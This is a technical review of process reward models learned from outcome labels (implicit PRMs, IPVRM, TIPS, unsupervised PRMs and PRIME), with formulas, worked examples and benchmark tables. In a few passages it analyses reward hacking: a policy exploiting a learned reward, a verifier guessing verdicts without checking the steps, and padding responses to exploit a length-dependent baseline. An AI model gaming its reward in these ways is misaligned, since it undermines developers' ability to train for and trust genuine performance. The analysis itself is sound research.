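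They also tested a rival explanation, that an implicit reward model has a harder job because it must learn to write right answers as well as recognise them. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit model ranked a valid route above an invalid one 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but it could not write any valid routes. This is possible because the score depends on a ratio of probabilities, so a right answer can go from one in a trillion to one in a billion and score clearly higher while remaining practically impossible to generate.

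These experiments did not measure step scores. However, a policy's wording can change a great deal during reinforcement learning while the subject stays the same, and implicit models handled this kind of change worse. Sensitivity to wording is also likely to harm the score of a single line more than a total over hundreds of tokens, where some errors cancel out.

### Training on every prefix

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* proposes a different loss for the same log-ratio. Its model, the Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM), learns to predict the final outcome from every prefix, meaning the response up to any given token. After t tokens, its score is

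v(t) = (β/t) Σ_{i≤t} log( π_φ(y_i | y_<i) / π_ref(y_i | y_<i) ).

This is the running total from the previous section divided by the number of tokens so far. Without the division, scores would generally grow with length, and long prefixes would look more certain than short ones. For a response of T tokens with outcome label l, the loss is

L = −(1/T) Σ_t [ l log σ(v(t) − m) + (1 − l) log(1 − σ(v(t) + m)) ].

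The margin m makes the task stricter than getting the sign of the score right, because prefixes of successful responses should score above +m and prefixes of failed ones below −m. The experiments used β = 10 and m = 5.

If the earlier three-step response, with 40 tokens per step and log-ratios of +10, −30 and +4, has a wrong final answer, the loss at the end of each step is as follows.

| After step | Tokens so far | Summed log-ratio | v | Loss |
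|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | +10 | +2.5 | 7.50 |
| 2 | 80 | −20 | −2.5 | 2.58 |
| 3 | 120 | −16 | −1.3 | 3.69 |

The old loss is the same for any scores that add up to the same total. The new one directly penalises the high score after step 1 because this response went on to fail. Step 1 may still be sound, in which case other responses that begin the same way will succeed and push its score back up. If seven of eight responses that share a prefix succeed and the margin is zero, the loss is lowest when σ(v) = 7/8, which is the soft rollout estimate, obtained without extra completions. Long prefixes almost never recur word for word, though, so the model has to pool evidence from similar ones.

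σ(v) is not a calibrated probability in the actual experiments. The margin pushes scores away from zero, and the training set contained one right and one wrong response for each problem, which hides how often the policy solves it. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* therefore treats σ(v) mainly as a way to separate good prefixes from bad ones. The target also depends on the policy that finishes the response, so it moves as the policy trains.

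The paper compares IPVRM with the implicit PRM, with a DPO version of it, and with Q-RM, an explicit model that scores tokens. The table gives average F1 on ProcessBench and average best-of-N accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems.

| Base model | Reward model | Best-of-N (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Implicit PRM | 25.1 | 25.4 |
| | DPO version | 26.3 | 27.8 |
| | Q-RM | 27.1 | 38.2 |
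| | IPVRM | 28.1 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Implicit PRM | 46.7 | 42.2 |
| | DPO version | 46.7 | 42.4 |
| | Q-RM | 47.3 | 45.3 |
| | IPVRM | 46.8 | 45.6 |

The new loss raised F1 by almost 14 points on the 0.6-billion-parameter base model and by 3.4 points on the 8-billion-parameter one, where the best-of-N scores were nearly equal. On the MATH part of ProcessBench, the 8-billion-parameter implicit PRM and IPVRM both scored 47.8. IPVRM beat Q-RM by less than a point on both base models, so the new loss mostly made the implicit method about as accurate as an explicit one. On two small Llama models, the gains over the implicit PRM were 6 and 8 points.

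The margin explains only a small part of the improvement. With m = 0, the smaller model's F1 was 37.0, far above the implicit PRM's 25.4. The implicit PRM's low score may be partly due to format, since all of these reward models were trained on solutions with labelled stages such as "assess" and "verify", and ProcessBench solutions look different. On the smaller model, the implicit PRM also did worse than EndoRM, which takes token rewards from the fine-tuned policy itself and scored 30.6. Some of what the implicit PRM learned from training on outcomes apparently did not carry over to the new format.

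Another experiment changed the weight of early and late prefixes in the loss. Emphasising late prefixes raised the smaller model's best-of-N accuracy on MATH from 45.2% to 46.5% but lowered its F1 from 39.1 to 37.2. Emphasising early prefixes lowered the accuracy to 43.1% and raised F1 to 40.1. Developers who tune a PRM by its best-of-N accuracy may therefore make it worse at finding errors.

### What a one-token change can show

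*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* also checked whether the scores predict success on 500 MATH problems. The researchers cut a response to each problem at a random point, took the five most probable next tokens, and let the policy finish the response once after each. Across the resulting 2,500 branches, the prefix value predicted the outcome with an AUC of 0.64. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

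An AUC of 0.64 is modest, and it is hard to interpret because the researchers used the absolute value of the score. This treats a strongly negative score like a strongly positive one, although the score is supposed to be negative for prefixes that lead to failure. The AUC therefore does not show how well the signed score works.

The change in score caused by the one added token had a correlation of only 0.02 with success, but the test could hardly have detected a good signal. A single completion is a noisy measure of the chance of success, and one token rarely changes that chance by much. If a token typically shifts it by 2 percentage points, even a perfect measurement of the shift would have a correlation of only about 0.04 with the outcome. With 2,500 branches, the standard error of the correlation is about 0.02, so the result is consistent with either a good signal or a useless one. Sampling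 many completions per branch, or measuring changes over whole steps, would make a better test. The paper treats the one-token change as a local hint for training, not as an estimate of long-run success, and reports that policies trained with IPVRM improved.

### Correct steps and promising steps

Zhang and colleagues distinguished the correctness of a step from the chance of success after it, and this difference explains some of the disagreement between tests. The policy can still reach the right answer after a wrong step, or fail to reach it after a correct one, for example when the step starts a valid calculation that is too long for the policy to finish.

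ProcessBench measures whether steps are correct, so even a perfect estimate of the policy's chance of success would misclassify some of them. Suppose the policy solves a hard problem 20% of the time. After a correct first step, the chance may still be 20%, and a cut-off of 0.5 would mark the step as wrong. On an easy problem, the policy might recover from an error 60% of the time, and the same cut-off would mark the erroneous step as correct. Using the change in the chance after each step helps, since the chance stays level in the first case and drops in the second. But a correct step can also lower the chance if it makes the problem harder to finish.

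*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* judges a step either by its own score or by the running total of scores so far. Suppose three steps have scores of +2.0, −1.5 and −1.0. Judged by their own scores, the first bad step is step 2. The running total is +2.0, +0.5 and −0.5, so it turns negative only at step 3, because step 1's score outweighs step 2's. On the smaller model, using each step's own score instead of the running total raised IPVRM's F1 from 32.1 to 39.1 and the implicit PRM's from 23.8 to 25.4. IPVRM's training loss applies to the running average, which always has the same sign as the running total and so is also a weaker guide to where an error is than each step's own score.

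A PRM with a low F1 may therefore still be usable as a reward, but developers should not use its scores to tell a user which line of a solution is wrong.

### Rewarding only the final verdict

Outcome labels can also train a generative verifier, which writes out its reasoning before it judges a solution. Fan and colleagues call their version TIPS (Thinking-Induced Process Supervision). Given a problem and a solution divided into steps, the verifier reasons, labels each step 1 or 0, and then predicts whether the answer is right. During reinforcement learning, it receives a reward of 1 if this prediction matches the outcome label and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels.

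For each solution, the verifier writes several judgements, and GRPO compares their rewards. Suppose it writes four judgements of the faulty rectangle solution, and two correctly conclude that the answer is wrong while the other two approve it. Fan and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that omits the division by the standard deviation, so every token in the two correct judgements, including the step labels, gets an advantage of +1/2. Even if one of them mistakenly marked step 2 as wrong, it gets the same advantage. Over many solutions, however, a verifier that marks correct steps as wrong will also reject right answers and lose reward, so training rewards careful checking as long as it leads to better verdicts.

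Fan and colleagues support this with a lower bound on how much the written reasoning Z reveals about the true step labels Y:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R).

R is the model's internal representation of the solution before it starts to reason, and D is the true outcome. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the outcome given R. The second is the uncertainty that corresponds to the verifier's error rate P_e, and the third is the uncertainty that would remain even if the step labels were known. If half the solutions are right, R gives no information about the outcome, the verifier is wrong 10% of the time, and the third term is 0.1 bits, then the bound is 1 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.43 bits.

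The bound does not show that the verifier can find the error. Its right-hand side is at most 1 bit, because the outcome has only two possible values. The reasoning could provide that bit by revealing only whether there is an error somewhere. Locating the first error in a five-step solution, or establishing that there is none, can take up to 2.6 bits. The case for TIPS therefore depends on its results.

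The training set had 3,200 solutions to MATH problems, each with an outcome label. Training raised the ProcessBench F1 of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 instruction model from 63.8 to 77.7, and that of the corresponding thinking model, which writes longer reasoning, from 60.3 to 85.2. Better mathematical ability alone does not explain the gains, because the instruction model's F1 fell to 62.8 when Fan and colleagues trained it to solve problems instead.

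Some of the thinking model's improvement may come from following the labelling instructions better. Before training, it scored 52.1 on the grade-school problems in GSM8K and 70.1 on the harder MATH problems. It could surely check grade-school arithmetic, so its low score there may have come from applying the wrong standard or reporting its findings badly. Its score also rose most on GSM8K, to 89.5.

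Training helped little without written reasoning. When Fan and colleagues had the instruction model output only labels, its F1 started at 47.5 and rose by 0.7 points in training, compared with 13.9 points with reasoning. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the final verdicts improved quickly but F1 peaked early and then fell, which suggests that the model had learned to guess the outcome without checking the steps properly. A version of the model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved on both measures. Fan and colleagues suggest stopping training when verdict accuracy levels off and the judgements start to get shorter. Both signs can be detected without step labels.

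Two annotators with PhD-level training examined 60 judgements by the trained instruction model. The model located the first error correctly in 47 of them. Its explanation was accurate in 38 of those 47 cases and wrong or incomplete in the other 9.

Gains were smaller on agent tasks. For three models, the share of first errors that the verifier located rose by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, to at most 49.1%. Fan and colleagues point out that an agent may fail because it never took a necessary action, in which case no single step is clearly wrong and the outcome is weak evidence about the steps.

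Getting better at finding errors also did little to help the thinking model choose answers. It picked a right answer from eight candidates 72.8% of the time before training and 73.3% after, although its F1 rose by 25 points. A majority vote was right 67.8% of the time, so most of the gain over voting came from a capable model reasoning about the solutions without any reward training.

### Training without labels

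Gadetsky and colleagues do without outcome labels as well. Their unsupervised PRM, or uPRM, learns from the judgements implicit in a language model's probabilities. They insert a plus sign after each step before a candidate error and a minus sign after the error, then measure the probability the language model assigns to these signs.

Suppose the language model gives a plus sign probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8 at the five steps of the rectangle solution. The probability that the first error is in step 3 is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 ≈ 0.49, and the probability that there is no error is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.21. The method uses the logarithms of these products as scores.

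Scoring one solution at a time in this way gives a simple judge. The new part of the method is scoring about 13 solutions together in one long text, so that the marks on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. The PRM proposes an error position for each solution, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the language model rates the whole set of positions as plausible. The language model also gives high ratings to repetitive patterns, such as marking the first step of every solution as wrong. Gadetsky and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty when more than about three quarters of the solutions are marked either wrong at the first step or entirely correct.

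They trained the uPRM on the solutions in PRM800K without the human labels, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model both as the judge and as the starting point for the PRM. This took about 5.5 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for an otherwise identical PRM trained on the human labels. The trained model scores each solution separately, so it takes no more compute to run than an ordinary PRM.

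Its F1 averaged 48.4 across the four parts of ProcessBench, compared with 37.2 for the simple judge. On Omni-MATH, the hardest part, it located 34% of the first errors, up from 19%. When choosing among eight answers, it was right 60.1% of the time, about as often as the PRM with human labels (60.0%).

The uPRM remained useful as a reinforcement learning reward for longer than the PRM trained on human labels, but it did not entirely prevent the policy from exploiting it. Gadetsky and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy is "an incomplete proxy for downstream utility". One possible reason is that policy updates depend on differences in score between rollouts, so a PRM that locates errors well still provides little training signal if it gives all of the policy's current rollouts nearly equal scores.

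### Comparison with PRMs trained on step labels

Fan and colleagues compared PRMs on ProcessBench, including some trained on step labels from people, rollout estimates and stronger language models. The table shows a selection of the results, with F1 on the easiest and hardest of ProcessBench's four parts and the average over all four.

| Model | Source of labels | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
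| Implicit PRM, Qwen3-4B, 3,200 solutions | Outcomes | 52.6 | 14.4 | 26.7 |
| Implicit PRM, Qwen3-4B, 197,000 solutions | Outcomes | 56.8 | 34.0 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shep | Rollout estimates | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| SCAN, Qwen3-4B | Rollout estimates | 81.3 | 45.0 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | People | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| UniversalPRM-7B | Stronger model | 85.8 | 66.4 | 74.3 |
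| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Rollouts and stronger model | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompted only | None | 52.1 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| TIPS, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Outcomes | 89.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |

The published PRMs started from different language models and used different data, so small gaps between their scores mean little. It is clearer that the implicit PRM is weak, because two groups got similar scores with different models and data. Fan and colleagues' larger version scored 41.5, and *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* reports 42.2 for its 8-billion-parameter version. IPVRM's 45.6 is a modest improvement, but still well below the best PRMs trained on labels from stronger models.

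Human labels do not guarantee a high score either. The model trained on the human-labeled PRM800K scored about 18 points below UniversalPRM-7B. The PRM trained on ordinary rollout estimates did much worse on harder problems, scoring 62.5 on grade-school problems and 7.7 on Olympiad-level ones. One reason may be that weak completers produce false labels on hard problems.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* concludes from its own experiments that step annotations remain particularly important for ProcessBench. A PRM that learned from pseudo-labels had a very low F1 there, and a Qwen model with large-scale step supervision scored highest. TIPS is an exception. It used no step labels, yet it beat every trained PRM in Fan and colleagues' comparison, as well as two prompted commercial models, GPT-5.4-Instruct (79.4) and Claude-4.7-Opus (79.3). OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning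 model from 2024, scored higher than TIPS, at 87.9.

This accuracy requires more computation in reinforcement learning. An implicit PRM scores every token by running each of its two language models over the response once. The TIPS instruction model generated about 1,800 tokens per judgement, so using it to judge the 1,024 rollouts in one of Cui and colleagues' training iterations would mean generating some 1.9 million extra tokens.

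## One training iteration with an updated reward model

Cui and colleagues published PRIME in February 2025 and revised it that September. PRIME refits an implicit PRM in every training iteration, which is feasible because implicit PRMs take few resources to train.

### Three copies of one model

PRIME uses three language models: the policy π_θ, the implicit PRM π_φ and the reference model π_ref. All three start as copies of the same model. For the main experiment, that model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base, which Cui and colleagues fine-tuned on 230,000 worked answers by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The policy and the PRM change during training, while the reference model stays fixed in the default setup.

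Each token's score, r_φ(y_t), is the scaled log-ratio from Yuan and colleagues, again with β = 0.05. The PRM and the reference model start out identical, so every token initially scores β log 1 = 0. The first policy update therefore uses only outcome rewards, and the PRM begins to affect updates only as it learns from rollouts.

The training set contained 457,000 mathematics problems and 27,000 programming problems. Cui and colleagues removed proofs, which are hard to check automatically, and rewrote multiple-choice questions to require a direct answer. Two strong language models helped screen the problems. Each problem was attempted five times and kept only if the answers agreed with each other and with the answer key. Correct keys are especially important in PRIME because a wrong one gives a wrong training signal to both the policy and the PRM.

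### From rollouts to a policy update

An iteration begins with 256 prompts. The policy generates four rollouts for each prompt, 1,024 in total, and the answer checker gives each rollout an outcome reward r_o(y). This reward is 1 or 0 for math problems and the fraction of tests passed for programming problems.

The training program then discards prompts that are too easy or too hard for the current policy. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes this filter as keeping only prompts with both right and wrong rollouts. With four rollouts, that means one, two or three right answers. The filter also balances the PRM's training data. The discarded prompts would have had outcome advantages of zero, but the process rewards of their rollouts could still have differed. If all four rollouts fail, only the PRM can distinguish a nearly correct attempt from a poor one, and PRIME does not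 use that information.

For the remaining rollouts, the program computes the token scores with the current PRM, then updates the PRM on the same rollouts. The update uses the cross-entropy loss given earlier, with r_o(y) as the label and σ(r_φ(y)) as the predicted chance of success, where r_φ(y) is the sum of the token scores. This loss accepts any label between 0 and 1. For example, if generated code passes seven of ten tests, the label can be 0.7, and the loss is lowest when σ(r_φ(y)) is also 0.7. Rewards outside this range would need rescaling or a different loss. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), which adapts the implicit PRM to agents, is therefore slightly too strict when it describes PRIME as applicable only to binary outcome rewards.

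Next, the program computes an advantage for each token of a rollout with T tokens:

A_t = Σ_{s=t}^{T} γ^(s−t) ( r_φ(y_s) − b ) + r_o(y) − b_o.

The sum runs over the token itself and all later tokens, and γ is the discount factor. The outcome baseline b_o is the mean outcome reward of the other three rollouts for the prompt, as in RLOO. The process baseline b comes from the PRM's scores for those three rollouts. Cui and colleagues compute the two parts separately and add them, because mixing the raw rewards may cause numerical instability.

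Finally, PPO's clipped update adjusts the policy using these advantages. The next iteration starts with new prompts, the updated policy and the updated PRM.

| Setting | Value in the main experiment |
|---|---|
| Prompts per iteration | 256 |
| Rollouts per prompt | 4 |
| Batch size, policy and PRM | 256 |
| Learning rate, policy | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Learning rate, PRM | 10⁻⁶ |
| Penalty on KL divergence | None |
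| Iterations | 592 |
| Hardware | 8 A800 GPUs |

The PRM's learning rate is twice the policy's. Without a KL penalty, nothing in the objective pulls the policy back towards its starting point. Clipping limits how far the policy moves in each iteration, but not how far it drifts over hundreds of iterations.

### What the token rewards add up to

With no discounting (γ = 1) and the baseline b left aside, the token rewards from token t to the end of the response have a simple sum. It is the score of the whole response minus the running total before token t:

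Σ_{s=t}^{T} r_φ(y_s) = r_φ(y) − q_{t−1}.

The running total q_{t−1} serves as a prefix value. The three-step response used earlier, with a total score of −0.8, has the following returns.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step score | +0.5 | −1.5 | +0.2 |
| Running total before the step | 0 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Return from the start of the step | −0.8 | −1.3 | +0.2 |

Step 2 has the lowest return. Step 1 has a positive score but a negative return because the response went wrong afterwards. Step 3 has a positive return because it raised the running total from −1.0 to −0.8.

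The running total depends only on what the policy has already written, so it is the same whichever token comes next. Subtracting it changes individual updates but not their average. For example, if the policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, both could be given an extra advantage of 1. When the policy picks the first token, the extra advantage raises that token's logit, the number from which the model computes its probability, in proportion to 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. When it picks the second, the extra advantage lowers the first token's logit in proportion to 0.8. The average change in the first token's logit is therefore 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.

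The prefix value therefore acts as a baseline. On average, the policy moves as if every token had received r_o(y) + r_φ(y), the checker's mark plus the PRM's score for the whole response. The PRM affects the expected update only through that whole-response score, just as an outcome reward model would. The token scores affect the noise in the updates. If the running total predicts the final score well, subtracting it removes much of the variation unrelated to the current token.

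This makes the PRM's weakness at locating errors less serious, because a wrong prefix value adds noise to the updates without biasing them. A wrong score for the whole response is a bigger problem because it changes what the policy is trained to maximize.

The result is exact only if the program scores the rollouts before the PRM trains on them, as PRIME does by default. Otherwise the prefix value would partly reflect how that particular response ended. Clipping also makes the result inexact, and so does the filter, because one rollout's outcome can decide whether the program discards the prompt. The sum also simplifies only without discounting. With a discount of 0.5 per step, the three returns would be −0.2, −1.4 and +0.2, and how the PRM divides the score among the steps would affect the policy's goal.

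### The process baseline and response length

The argument above left out the baseline b, which can bring back a dependence on length. Cui and colleagues describe this baseline in three conflicting ways.

Their main formula subtracts the average whole-response score of the other three rollouts at every token. If that average is −0.6 and the response has 120 tokens, this adds 72 to the first token's advantage, while the outcome part can never exceed 1. The formula is probably a notation error. They may have meant to subtract an average score per token, since their GRPO version first divides each score by the length of its response and they describe using "averaged implicit process rewards". In an appendix on the loss function, however, they subtract the other rollouts' average score from the response's score only once.

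If the other three responses also have 120 tokens each, their average score per token is −0.6/120 = −0.005. The faulty response has an outcome advantage of −2/3, as in the first section's table. The table below gives the advantages at the first token of each step under the two plausible readings.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return without a baseline | −0.80 | −1.30 | +0.20 |
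| Baseline subtracted once | −0.20 | −0.70 | +0.80 |
| Baseline subtracted at every token | −0.20 | −0.90 | +0.40 |
| Full advantage, subtracted once | −0.87 | −1.37 | +0.13 |
| Full advantage, subtracted at every token | −0.87 | −1.57 | −0.27 |

The two readings disagree about whether to encourage the start of step 3. On average this disagreement would not matter if all responses had the same length, because the number of tokens still to come would then be fixed at every point. Real responses vary in length, and the policy's choices affect how long they run. Subtracting b at every token gives

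Σ_{s=t}^{T} ( r_φ(y_s) − b ) = r_φ(y) − q_{t−1} − (T − t + 1) b.

The last term depends on how many tokens the policy goes on to write, so it does not cancel on average as a true baseline would. It adds a bonus of −b for each token. If the faulty response had reached the same total of −0.8 in 240 tokens instead of 120, the process part of its first token's advantage would be −0.8 + 240 × 0.005 = +0.4 instead of −0.2. A policy could exploit this by padding a weak response with neutral text to offset its low score. If b is positive, each extra token reduces the reward instead.

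Early in training, b is more likely to be negative because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model. The identity for the running total implies that whole-response scores average at most zero over the reference model's own responses. As the policy moves away from the reference model, b can change sign.

The per-token version's one advantage is that its correction shrinks towards the end of the response, as the remaining reward does, whereas a single subtraction applies the full correction even to the last token. A baseline that uses a typical response length would keep this advantage without rewarding extra tokens.

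Cui and colleagues also note that an implicit PRM's scores contain a prompt-dependent offset, because each language model's probabilities must sum to 1. They argue that the offset is harmless because the leave-one-out baseline cancels it. This is true if the program subtracts the baseline once per response, but the per-token version cancels the offset only when the responses have equal lengths. Their ablations do not test the offset separately, so its effect on the trained policy is unknown.

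### Using the PRM for rewards or as a baseline

Cui and colleagues also interpret PRIME as potential-based reward shaping, a method that Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. The extra reward for each step is the change in some potential, such as an estimate of how promising the current position is. These changes add up to the final potential minus the initial one. If the final potential is the same for every complete response, the extra rewards can't change which policy is best, though they may speed up learning.

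PRIME does not satisfy that condition because its potential is the running total, which ends at r_φ(y), and that value differs between responses. If the PRM scores a right answer −1.2 and a wrong one +0.1, adding the checker's marks gives rewards of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and 0 + 0.1 = +0.1, so the policy learns to prefer the wrong answer. For this to happen, the PRM must score the wrong answer more than 1 point higher, which at β = 0.05 is a difference of more than 20 in the log-ratio. Over 1,390 tokens, the average length of answers in the fine-tuning data, an average difference of about 1.4% in each token's probability ratio is enough. The optimal policy stays the same only if the PRM's mistakes never outweigh the checker's mark.

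Removing r_φ(y) at the end of each response would restore the guarantee. The return from token t would then be −q_{t−1}, so the PRM would serve as a value model that supplies a baseline for the outcome reward. Cui and colleagues tested this version against three others. REINFORCE, the simplest, gives every token the outcome reward with no baseline. In the table, V is the prediction of a separate value network. The third column gives average accuracy on seven sets of mathematics and programming problems after 240 training steps. The last column leaves out AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

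| Version | Advantage of token t | All seven (%) | Without AIME (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | r_o(y) | 36.0 | 40.8 |
| Value network as baseline | r_o(y) − V(y_<t) | 35.8 | 40.2 |
| PRM as baseline | r_o(y) − q_{t−1} | 36.6 | 40.0 |
| PRM for rewards | r_o(y) + r_φ(y) − q_{t−1} | 37.8 | 42.9 |

Using the PRM for rewards gave the best average across all seven sets, 1.2 points above the PRM baseline. The lead is this small because the version with PRM rewards solved two AIME problems and the PRM baseline solved five. On the other six sets, it was ahead on five and level on one, with an average lead of about 3 points. Its outcome reward curve during training was also better. Each version appears to have been run only once, so the exact size of the lead is uncertain.

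Cui and colleagues conclude that PRMs work better as reward models than as value models, but the formulas suggest a narrower conclusion. The last two versions differ only by r_φ(y), which is the same for every token in the response. The experiment therefore shows that adding the PRM's score for the whole response helps, but not that separate scores for each token do. A more direct test would give every token r_o(y) + r_φ(y) without subtracting the running total, as a refitted outcome reward model would, but none of the four versions does this.

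The PRM baseline was also poorly scaled for a reward of 0 or 1. A good baseline for such a reward is close to the chance of success. If that chance is 0.4, a right answer gets an advantage of +0.6 and a wrong one gets −0.4. The running total used as the PRM baseline starts at zero and is often negative. If it were −0.5, a right answer would get +1.5 and even a wrong one would get +0.5. Applying the sigmoid function to the running total would at least have kept the baseline between 0 and 1.

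A learned score for the whole response helps even though the program already has the checker's mark. One possible reason is that the mark treats all right answers alike, while the PRM can give a lower score to a right answer whose reasoning resembles that of failed responses. This would discourage lucky answers, such as those where two mistakes cancel out. Rewards that vary among right answers also give the policy more to learn from in each group of four. However, using the PRM's score also brings its mistakes into the reward.

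Cui and colleagues also tried PRIME with different ways of computing advantages. After 240 steps, the leave-one-out version averaged 41.0% on the seven sets, compared with 39.4% for PPO and 37.8% for both GRPO and REINFORCE. They chose the leave-one-out version and described PPO's value network as redundant.

### The PRM's starting point, size and loss

Developers usually train a reward model before using it in reinforcement learning. To test whether this helps, Cui and colleagues trained EurusPRM, an implicit PRM that started from the same fine-tuned model as the policy, on responses written by Llama and Qwen models. They report using 500,000 additional samples, although the response counts in their data table add up to about 660,000. They then ran PRIME with EurusPRM as the starting PRM and, separately, with an unmodified copy of the fine-tuned model, updating the PRM during training in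 both runs.

The untrained copy led to clearly higher training rewards and test accuracy. Cui and colleagues suggest that it suffers less from distribution shift because all of its training data come from the policy itself. Another possible reason is that its scores are all zero at the start, so they cannot push the policy in the wrong direction. EurusPRM gives large scores from the first iteration, some of them wrong, and updating takes time to correct them. EurusPRM learned from other models' responses, so pretraining a reward model on the policy's own responses would show which explanation matters more.

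The PRM can also start from a base model that has not been fine-tuned on worked answers. Cui and colleagues tried this with 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. The 7-billion-parameter policy learned much faster than the fine-tuned one, but progress levelled off after about 50 steps, possibly because the responses became less diverse.

The PRM can differ in size from the policy, but both must use the same tokenizer. A 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8% accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems when trained with PRMs of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, respectively. These differences are too small to favour any size. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models gave better results, but they trained their models in advance on a large set of comparisons and then kept them fixed. PRIME's PRM learns from a limited stream of recent rollouts, which may not be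 enough for a larger model to benefit from its size.

In the default order, the PRM scores the rollouts before it trains on them. Cui and colleagues also tried updating the PRM first and then scoring the same rollouts with the new version. This made the PRM more accurate at distinguishing right responses from wrong ones, but the policy's training rewards stayed close to those of the default order. The higher accuracy is hard to interpret because the PRM had just trained on the labels of the responses it was scoring. A PRM that had memorised those labels would have perfect accuracy but add no information to what the checker had already provided. Scoring first gives a fairer measure of how well the PRM judges new responses and avoids the bias in the prefix values described above.

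The choice of loss made little difference either. After 96 steps, training the PRM with DPO on pairs of right and wrong responses led to an average accuracy of 32.4% on five sets of mathematics problems, compared with 32.3% for cross-entropy. Cui and colleagues chose cross-entropy because it uses less memory. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* instead uses a DPO-style pairwise loss, with the most recent policy as the reference model. A pairwise loss depends only on which of two attempts did better, so it can handle outcome scores on any scale.

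### What updating costs

In the main setup, updating the PRM takes almost as long as updating the policy. The table breaks down Cui and colleagues' timings.

| Part of an iteration | Outcome rewards only (seconds) | PRIME (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Generating rollouts | 282.4 | 281.7 |
| Updating the policy | 157.9 | 156.6 |
| Updating the PRM | 0 | 150.9 |
| Other work | 90.4 | 91.1 |
| Total | 530.7 | 680.3 |

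The paper gives the extra time as 24%, not the 28% calculated earlier from these timings. If every iteration took 680 seconds, the full run of 592 iterations would take about 112 hours on the eight GPUs, including 25 hours for the PRM.

The extra time is spent running the reference model and the PRM forward over every response that passes the filter to compute token probabilities, then running a backward pass through the PRM to compute how its weights should change. A backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the PRM accounts for roughly three quarters of the extra work and the reference model for the rest. Scoring the rollouts again after the update would add another forward pass. Developers can avoid the reference model's pass by using the policy's recorded probabilities as the reference, which led to similar training rewards. They could also reduce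 the PRM's share by using a smaller one, since its size mattered little.

The PRM also takes up memory. Training a model with the AdamW optimiser, which Cui and colleagues used, typically requires about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's running averages. A 7-billion-parameter PRM therefore needs about 112 gigabytes, plus memory for processing the text. The fixed reference model needs only its weights, which take up about 14 gigabytes at 2 bytes per parameter. Cui and colleagues report that PRIME required no extra GPU memory, because their training software moves the policy and the generation engine into ordinary computer memory while it updates the PRM. The machine needs enough ordinary memory to hold both, and moving them takes time.

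PRIME adds proportionally less training time when responses are longer. It added only about 18% in an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, where responses could be up to about 8,000 tokens long. The policy generates a response one token at a time, whereas the PRM can process all the tokens in parallel, so generation takes up a larger share of each iteration as responses get longer.

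Cui and colleagues also compared PRIME, which updates an implicit PRM during training, with VinePPO (Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2024), which estimates prefix values from fresh rollouts. They used each method to train a 1.1-billion-parameter model on MATH for 96 steps on eight GPUs. VinePPO took 13.94 hours (about 8.7 minutes per step), more than 11 times as long as PRIME, which took 1.22 hours (about 46 seconds per step). Validation accuracy was nearly equal, at 18.4% for VinePPO and 18.8% for PRIME.

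## Verifiers retrained with the policy, and policies that score themselves

PRIME keeps its step scores current by refitting a separate language model in every iteration. *RL Tango* (2025) replaces that model with a verifier that writes out a judgement of each step. SPRO takes the scores from the policy and has no separate model (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2025, *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning*).

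These methods all need a program that can check the answer. For tasks without one, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) refits a reward model called MetaRM on human critiques, and *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) refits its reward model on choices between pairs of responses.

| Method | What gives the scores | Labels | When it changes |
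|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | Implicit PRM | Answer checker | In every iteration |
| Tango | Verifier that writes its judgements | Answer checker | Once per three policy updates |
| SPRO | The policy | Answer checker, through the policy's own training | With every policy update |
| MetaRM | Reward model that outputs a number | Human preferences and critiques | Before every policy update |
| Asghari and colleagues | Reward model for whole responses | Simulated human choices | After every 64 choices |

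### Tango's two rewards

In Tango, the policy puts each step of its solution between tags, which settles where steps begin and end. The verifier reads the problem and the solution but not the answer key. It comments on each step, marks it correct or incorrect, and ends with a verdict on the whole solution. If the solution has K steps, the policy's reward for step k is

r_k = +1/K if the verifier marks the step correct, and −1/K if it marks it incorrect.

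The policy also gets the usual outcome reward of 1 or 0 from the answer checker. The verifier's own reward is

r_v = c + 0.8 f,

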